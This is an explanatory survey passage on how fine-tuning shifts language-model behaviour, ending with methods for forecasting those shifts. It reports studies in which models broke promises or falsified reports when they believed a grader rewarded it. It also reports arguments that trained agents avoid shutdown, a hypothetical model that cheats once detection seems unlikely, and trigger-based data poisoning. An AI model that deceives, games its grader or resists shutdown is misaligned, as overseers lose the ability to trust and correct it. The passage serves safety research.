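Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the models. This second network breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They found the features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

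Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, including villains. Training on bad car advice strengthens a villain character because this makes the bad advice more likely, which lowers the training loss. It also makes the villain's other habits more likely.

A model could learn to give bad advice only about cars. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes an earlier study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that such narrow solutions exist. But for weights of the same size, the broad solution, in which the model behaves badly on other topics too, fits the data better and is less sensitive to small disturbances. Training may therefore act as if it included a hidden penalty on large weights. The revealed-preference inequality allows for hidden penalties, but a developer can't use it to determine which solution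 has the smaller penalty.

Changing the learning rate doesn't seem enough to select the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None produced clearly better behaviour on other questions at a similar training loss.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, they measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training prompts in the original model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 at each network's best-performing layer. Models that were only told to act evil did not show this pattern.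 Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model adopt the same evil character on every prompt. The persona feature could still play a role, because how strongly a prompt activates it could depend on how similar the prompt is to the training data.

Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with 35 small training steps on secure code or correct health advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but it depended largely on their good answers being much longer than their bad ones. With the longer good answers, the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again, which looked like hysteresis. After they equalized the lengths,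 the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

### Good data with bad effects elsewhere

Even good training data can cause misalignment. Telling scientists to keep their research data is sensible, but an app that keeps its users' sensitive data may violate their privacy. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small language models on about 1,000 examples of appropriate advice about keeping and sharing data. The share of misaligned answers to questions about users' privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. Training on examples where choosing animals by sex is normal, such as livestock breeding, had a larger effect on questions about gender equality.

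The researchers had written test questions that resembled the training examples. Rewording the questions reduced the effect without eliminating it.

Adding general safety data didn't reliably help, even with four times as much of it as training data, but adding good answers to questions from the affected domain did. The formula for J(π) would suggest this, since general safety examples can leave d(x) at zero for questions about users' privacy.

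### When clean data strengthens the effect

Adding clean data can also make a problem worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on "poisoned" examples, which were associated with an unwanted trait and shared a trigger, such as a name in the prompt. These examples had little effect on their own. But when the researchers added clean examples of the same task without the trigger, the models learned to show the trait on unrelated prompts that contained the trigger.

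In a harmless version of the experiment, the poisoned examples were outdated bird names and the trait was answering like someone from the 19th century. Adding bird names that are still in use raised the share of such answers in Qwen3-8B from 8.1% to 71.9% when the trigger was present. The share stayed low without the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data can't show which one the trait depends on. The model mostly links the trait to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. When clean examples are added, they contain the task without the trait, so the model links the trait to the trigger instead. A small regression model based on this idea reproduces the main pattern, including the stronger effect at intermediate mixtures of poisoned and clean data when the dataset size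 is fixed. It doesn't explain why enough poisoned data sometimes produces the effect without any clean data.

The two kinds of data are complements, like the tests and reports in the coding example, because their combined effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Scoring each training example separately and adding up the scores would miss this, as would a safety test on the poisoned data alone.

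The effect of clean data therefore depends on which inputs it covers as well as how much of it there is. In Bakman and colleagues' experiments, the examples that helped came from the domain where behaviour had gone wrong. Clarke and colleagues' clean examples came from the training task, so they did not cover ordinary prompts containing the trigger.

### When the reward itself generalizes badly

In RLHF, the reward model is also a fine-tuned network, so training it on one subject can change the rewards it gives on others. Puri and Prakash trained a leading open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. In seven fields outside the training data, the share of pairs in which the model scored the harmful answer higher rose from 0% to an average of 86% after medical training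 and 97% after financial training. As a control, they trained another copy to score the politer of two sound medical answers higher.

The table covers all eight fields, including the one used for training. A negative lead means that the sound answer scored higher on average.

| Training pairs | Prefers harm: advice | Prefers harm: open-ended questions | Average lead of harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
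| None (original) | 0% | 0.5% | −37.1 |
| Polite medical | 9.5% | 0.1% | −3.0 |
| Harmful medical | 87.6% | 16.9% | 2.6 |
| Harmful financial | 97.6% | 36.9% | 3.6 |

The change would be easy to miss, because the two harmful models scored only about five points below the original on the benchmark RewardBench 2, and above another reward model that nobody had tampered with.

If developers then use one of these reward models to train a language model on all eight kinds of advice, the objective really has changed on those inputs, and the earlier theorems apply to that second stage of training. The formula for the KL-regularized policy depends on the lead divided by β. Even the politeness training, which shrank the average lead of sound advice from 37 to 3, therefore weakens the optimal policy's preference for sound advice roughly as much as multiplying β by 12 would. (Developers could avoid this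 by rescaling the rewards.)

### Training and the trained model as separate optimizers

Training is an optimization process that selects weights. The model it produces may also be an optimizer, meaning that it chooses actions that advance some goal, and that goal may differ from the training objective. For example, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but few people try to have as many as they can.

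There are good reasons to doubt that a model trained with rewards will try to get as much reward as possible. Policy gradient methods strengthen whatever computations led to reward, so a coding model that earns reward by working out how to sort a list gets better at sorting lists. If the model has never tried to edit its own score, training does not push it towards doing so. Some theorems guarantee that training converges to an optimal policy, but they assume that the algorithm keeps trying every action.

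Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as solving the user's problem. A high reward in training therefore doesn't show that a model aims at reward.

These arguments are weaker for language models than for agents trained from scratch. Pre-training exposes a language model to text about graders and rewards, so it may reason about its grader early in reinforcement learning, and training can then reinforce that reasoning.

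### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the **training-compatible goal set** as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training are optimal. For example, an agent in the video game CoinRun was trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

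If an agent never visited certain states in training, swapping the rewards of those states turns one goal compatible with its training into another. Krakovna and Kramar use this to argue that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Suppose the agent can either shut down or continue to any of nine states, each of which it can revisit indefinitely. All rewards are zero or positive. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the reward for any of the nine states repeatedly. So if it gives enough weight to the future, shutdown is best only when the shutdown reward is higher than each of the other nine. Swapping the shutdown reward with any of those nine makes continuing better. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has nine counterparts that favour continuing, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least 90% of the compatible goals.

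This result assumes that the agent learns a goal, that every compatible goal is equally likely, and that the new situation never leads back to a state from training. The assumption of equal likelihood is especially doubtful for language models. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, what a model learned depended heavily on its pre-training and the format of the data, so counting compatible goals may be a poor way to predict which one it learns.

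### Measuring reward-seeking

One compatible goal is to produce whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far OpenAI models pursue this goal. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), one of these models answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

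Such examples are hard to interpret, because a model may suspect that a note about its grader is a test. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

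| Saved version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Other tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, while the gaps between those other three changed comparatively little.

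The method also gave sensible results on models whose training was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tests. Switching the grader's preferred style shifted behaviour in the model based on gpt-oss-120b by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the average shift was only 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

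The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tests were short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break promises much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

### When comparative statics applies to the model's own choices

In these experiments, the model is the chooser, and the parameter t is its belief about what the grader rewards. A simple logit model shows what the results measure. Let s_G be the weight that the model gives to the grader's wishes, s_L the weight that it gives to the leadership's, and v its inclination to break the promise for any other reason. The log-odds of breaking the promise are

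v + s_G − s_L if the grader rewards finishing, and

v − s_G + s_L if the grader rewards honesty.

The difference is 2(s_G − s_L), so the experiment measures how much more weight the model gives the grader than the leadership. A model that gave them large but equal weights would show no difference. The table's figures give a difference of about 0.75 for the early version of o3 and 4.2 for the late one. If both versions absorbed the documents equally well and their choices were equally noisy, the grader's extra weight grew between fivefold and sixfold.

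If a model does seek reward, this kind of comparative statics can predict its behaviour on inputs outside training. Suppose the coding model believes the grader detects special-casing with probability p and subtracts 0.60 when it does. The model expects to earn 0.90 − 0.60p by cheating and 0.60 by attempting the task honestly, so it cheats when p is below 0.5. It could be honest throughout training, where detection is nearly certain, and cheat after release if it believes detection is unlikely. Doubling the penalty lowers the switching point to 0.25, but no penalty deters a model that believes it will never be caught. A model that is honest out of habit would behave the same way at every p.

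These predictions require a model that has a reasonably stable goal and chooses based on that goal and its beliefs. Developers also need to know what the model believes and which options it considers. Retraining can change the goal as well as the beliefs, so it is safer to vary the beliefs while changing the model as little as possible.

Developers could test the assumption of a stable goal by giving copies of a model several beliefs about the chance of detection. If the model seeks reward, cheating should never become more common as the believed chance rises. Højmark and colleagues compared only two opposite beliefs, so their results don't show whether o3's behaviour changes gradually or jumps between them.

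## Forecasting a fine-tuned model's behaviour before training it

Developers usually want to know how a particular training run will change a model. The objective doesn't determine the model's behaviour on inputs that training doesn't cover, and influence functions and other derivatives are reliable only for small changes. Researchers have therefore built methods that forecast behaviour from the training data, the original model's internal activity, or other models trained earlier. We can test these methods by comparing their forecasts with how the model behaves after training.

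A forecast can be right about the sign of a change, the ranking of several changes, or their size. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its answers, and training on one dataset would raise this to 20%, while training on another would raise it to 60%. Forecasts of 8% and 12%, respectively, would have the right sign and ranking, but a developer who relied on them would badly underestimate how much flattery each dataset would cause.

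### Persona vectors

In work with Anthropic in 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes how to compute one for "evil". The researchers generate 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses, discard the unsuitable pairs, and subtract the model's average activity on the helpful responses from its average activity on the evil ones.

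To screen a dataset, a developer runs it through the original model and measures how far the model's activations lie along the trait's vector. Using this score as a forecast assumes that the trait keeps the same direction during training, and that training moves the model along that direction roughly in proportion to the score. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support to the first assumption, as it found that vectors from early in pre-training could still strengthen the same traits in the finished model.

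The second assumption did less well when Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Knowingly Wrong*. They made 20 datasets of wrong answers, with five levels of wrongness in each of four subjects (mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports). Within a subject, the dishonesty score rose with the wrongness of the answers (median rank correlation 0.80). Across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty score's correlation with the misalignment that training caused was only 0.05, because the subjects started from different baselines. The Machiavellianism score's correlation was 0.78, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which trait to rely on.

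The researchers also taught Qwen3.6-27B the same false facts in two ways. One dataset came from a model instructed to assert the false fact, and the other from a model instructed to describe a world where it was true. The first caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, but the two datasets had similar scores on most traits. On the seven facts compared individually, the first dataset always scored higher on sycophancy, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But only the difference in sycophancy was statistically clear for all seven, and that may just reflect the instruction to assert something.

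The original model's beliefs were more informative. Within each subject, the more strongly it disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions. However, these correlations are based on ranking only five datasets per subject.

### Simulating training without changing the weights

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast an actual rate of behaviour. Their method has four steps:

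1. Run the original model on each training example and record its activity at the last token, in every layer.
2. Average this activity over the examples.
3. Ask the original model the test questions while adding a multiple of the average to its activity.
4. Count how often the unwanted behaviour appears.

This treats training as a shift in the model's activity that is the same for every question. For one dataset and Qwen3-14B, the forecast took 449 seconds of computation, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

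The test datasets seemed to have nothing to do with pandas, Ronald Reagan or the other targets, yet training on them could change how often a model named the target as its favourite animal, leader or place. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method forecast that the model would name pandas 23.2% of the time. After training, it did so 63.4% of the time. The results for Qwen3-14B varied more:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
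|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two of these forecasts are close, one has the right sign but is far too small, and one has the wrong sign. A larger multiple of the constant shift doesn't fix the Reagan forecast. In a separate test, the rate reached about 20% at a multiple of 2, still far short of the effect of training, and then fell at 3, where the model began to produce repetitive nonsense.

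Wang and colleagues also chose the multiple between 0 and 8 that gave the "best result". If "best" means the highest rate, the method can never forecast a fall, because a multiple of 0 leaves the model unchanged. If it means the rate closest to the trained model's, the forecast relies on the result it is supposed to predict.

The ranking was poor in their safety tests. The method correctly forecast that four datasets would each make Qwen3-14B less safe, but it rated two sets of ordinary instructions as riskier than two sets of code, and the trained models came out the other way round. (The actual rates of unsafe answers differed by only six percentage points, so noise may have affected the order.)

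### Reading the dataset

A language model can also read the training data and predict how fine-tuning on it will change a model's behaviour. This method does not assume that the change is small or linear, but the prediction is a judgement that no theorem supports.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides a large test for such predictions. The researchers searched automatically for small datasets that look ordinary but induce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed, and found 6,575 of them. One contains everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. About 72% of the datasets induced the same behaviour in all five other models tested, which suggests that much of the effect can be predicted from the data alone.

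In 86% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, GPT-5.6 Sol named a behaviour that the dataset induces, compared with 63% for machine learning researchers. Random guessing would score 50%, because most datasets induce several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. In 57% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol named the specific behaviour that the search had aimed for, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% by chance. Its other correct answers were mostly "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induce, so giving that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers did.

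Every dataset in the sample had a side effect, so the study can't show how often a reader would raise a false alarm. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) included harmless datasets and asked whether training would significantly increase a given kind of misbehaviour. Their score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to a case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that simply read 100 examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast the effect of training on themselves scored 0.45.

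A more structured method reached 0.80 on new datasets and on stronger models than those used to fit it. It combines four numbers in a simple regression: how often this misbehaviour has followed training in the past, how strongly the data encourages it, how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour in general, and how often the original model misbehaves. A language model reads the data to estimate the second and third numbers.

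When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers, it ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were much worse, with an average squared error of 0.206 compared with 0.134 for the regression. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have been more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities, with an error of about 0.17.

Even the regression forecasts only whether misbehaviour will increase, not by how much. Its outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions. Using the forecasts to remove risky training examples usually improved the trained models' performance on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

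In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal features to list the concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected responses in preference data. The list gives developers hypotheses to check, including some about behaviours nobody had thought to ask about. Using this method, they found that training on Dolci, a common open dataset, makes a model's safeguards easier to bypass with prompts.

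### Forecasting how far a trait spreads

We can forecast the size of a side effect more easily once we know how well the model has learned the intended behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and measured the same trait in other fields. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become −1, 0 and 1. Plotted against each other on this scale, the rates inside and outside the training field lay close to a straight line. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a rise from 50% to 84% inside the field would accompany a rise from 16% to 31% outside it.

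Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. A line fitted to four models typically explained 67% of the variation in the fifth model's unsafe answers and 94% in its sycophantic ones. But the slope sometimes differed. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medical questions, it was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. Updating only the last few layers also tended to flatten the line for unsafe answers.

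This is only a partial forecast, because it requires the trained model's rate inside the field. A developer might estimate that rate from the share of bad examples in the data, but Mukherjee and colleagues used measured rates.

### Averaging the weights of trained models

A developer who has trained models at two settings can try to predict how a model trained at a setting between them would behave. In the rewarded soups method, the developer trains one model for each reward, all from the same reference model, and averages the models' weights in proportion to the importance of each reward.

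The two-weight network from earlier, whose output is w₁w₂, shows when averaging weights works. The weights (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) give outputs of 1 and 1.21, and averaging the weights gives an output of 1.1025, close to the midpoint of 1.105. But (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give 1, while averaging them gives 1.56. Averaging relies on the trained models being close enough that the network behaves almost linearly between them.

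*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) proves a bound of this kind, in which the loss from averaging depends on the distance between the two models. In its experiments on motion-generation models, the averaged models earned more than the average of the two original rewards. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the separate models differ too much, their average can do badly on every reward. A high reward also doesn't prove that the averaged model behaves like one trained on the combined reward.

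### Combining output probabilities

Combining the models' probabilities has a firmer basis. The formula for the KL-regularized policy can be rearranged as

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z.

Dividing β by k multiplies r(y)/β by k. The optimal policy for a penalty of β/k is therefore proportional to

π_ref(y) · (π*(y)/π_ref(y))ᵏ.

If π₁ and π₂ are optimal for two rewards at the same β, the optimal policy for the average of the rewards is proportional to √(π₁(y)π₂(y)).

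With β = 0.1, the coding model cheats 58.5% of the time at a penalty of 0 and 2.5% at 0.40. Averaging these rates gives 30.5% for a penalty of 0.20, which is too high. Multiplying the two models' probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling so they sum to 1 gives exactly the right rate, 16%. This method doesn't assume that the change in penalty is small, but both models must be optimal and able to represent any policy.

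Applying the formula to whole outputs requires a sum over every possible output. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead applies it to one token at a time and rescales the probabilities after each token. This is an approximation, because the correct probability for an early token depends on the value of its possible continuations at the new β.

Suppose the reference model chooses equally often between method A, which earns a reward of 0.069, and method B. Method B has a good version that earns 0.110 and a bad version that earns 0, and the reference model writes the two versions equally often. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still chooses each method half the time, but it writes the good version of B three times as often as the bad one. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy writes the good version of B about 97% of the time. The token-by-token rule still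 picks A half the time, because the choice between methods didn't change at β = 0.1 and the rule has no change to amplify. The rule is exact only in special cases, such as when the rescaling factor doesn't depend on the text so far.

The approximation nevertheless worked well in tests. Liu and colleagues trained a summarizer at β = 0.1, used it to imitate models trained at penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained models at those penalties for comparison. A judge model's preferences between summaries were similar for the imitations and the retrained models. Averaging weights instead took less compute to run but performed worse.

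*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) tested combinations of rewards, mostly on a model with 0.6 billion weights. It used one model trained for correct mathematics and another trained on response length to forecast the results of training on three mixtures of the two rewards. The forecasts were within 1.3 percentage points of the trained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average response length.

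For mixtures of simple rewards such as readability, the plain formula underestimated the change. The formula implies that the effects of different rewards partly cancel, but GRPO rescales rewards, so training on a mixture moves a model about as far as training on one reward. With a correction for this rescaling, the forecasts typically recovered 83 to 100% of the gain in reward. For models trained with DPO, the forecasts matched the reward but not the behaviour. The forecast policy was closer than the original model to the trained policy in only 13 of 32 cases.

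The method can also forecast the effect of a new reward by finding the combination of existing models that best fits the new reward's scores on sample outputs. A poor fit is a useful warning that the forecast may be wrong. Of the 27 forecasts with a poor fit, 15 failed badly, compared with 3 of the 23 with a good fit.

### Sign, ranking and size

The methods answer somewhat different questions, so the table is a rough guide.

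| Method | Sign | Ranking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Not reliable enough to use alone | Good within a subject, unreliable across subjects | No forecast |
| Shifting the model's activity | Usually right | Unreliable | Often far too small |
| A model reading the data | Often right if the data has an effect | Weak | No forecast |
| Regression on four numbers | Better than chance | Fairly good | Probability of an increase only |
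| Line between fields | Good | Good | Good for sycophancy, fair for unsafe answers |
| Averaging weights | Good if the models are close | Good if the models are close | Rough |
| Combining probabilities | Good | Good | Good for mixtures of known rewards |

The methods that best forecast the size of a change in behaviour all need models that have already been trained. The most accurate of them, which combines probabilities, has mainly succeeded at forecasting what the reward measures. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested it on unintended effects, and a rare exploit missing from the sample outputs could make a forecast badly wrong without worsening the fit.
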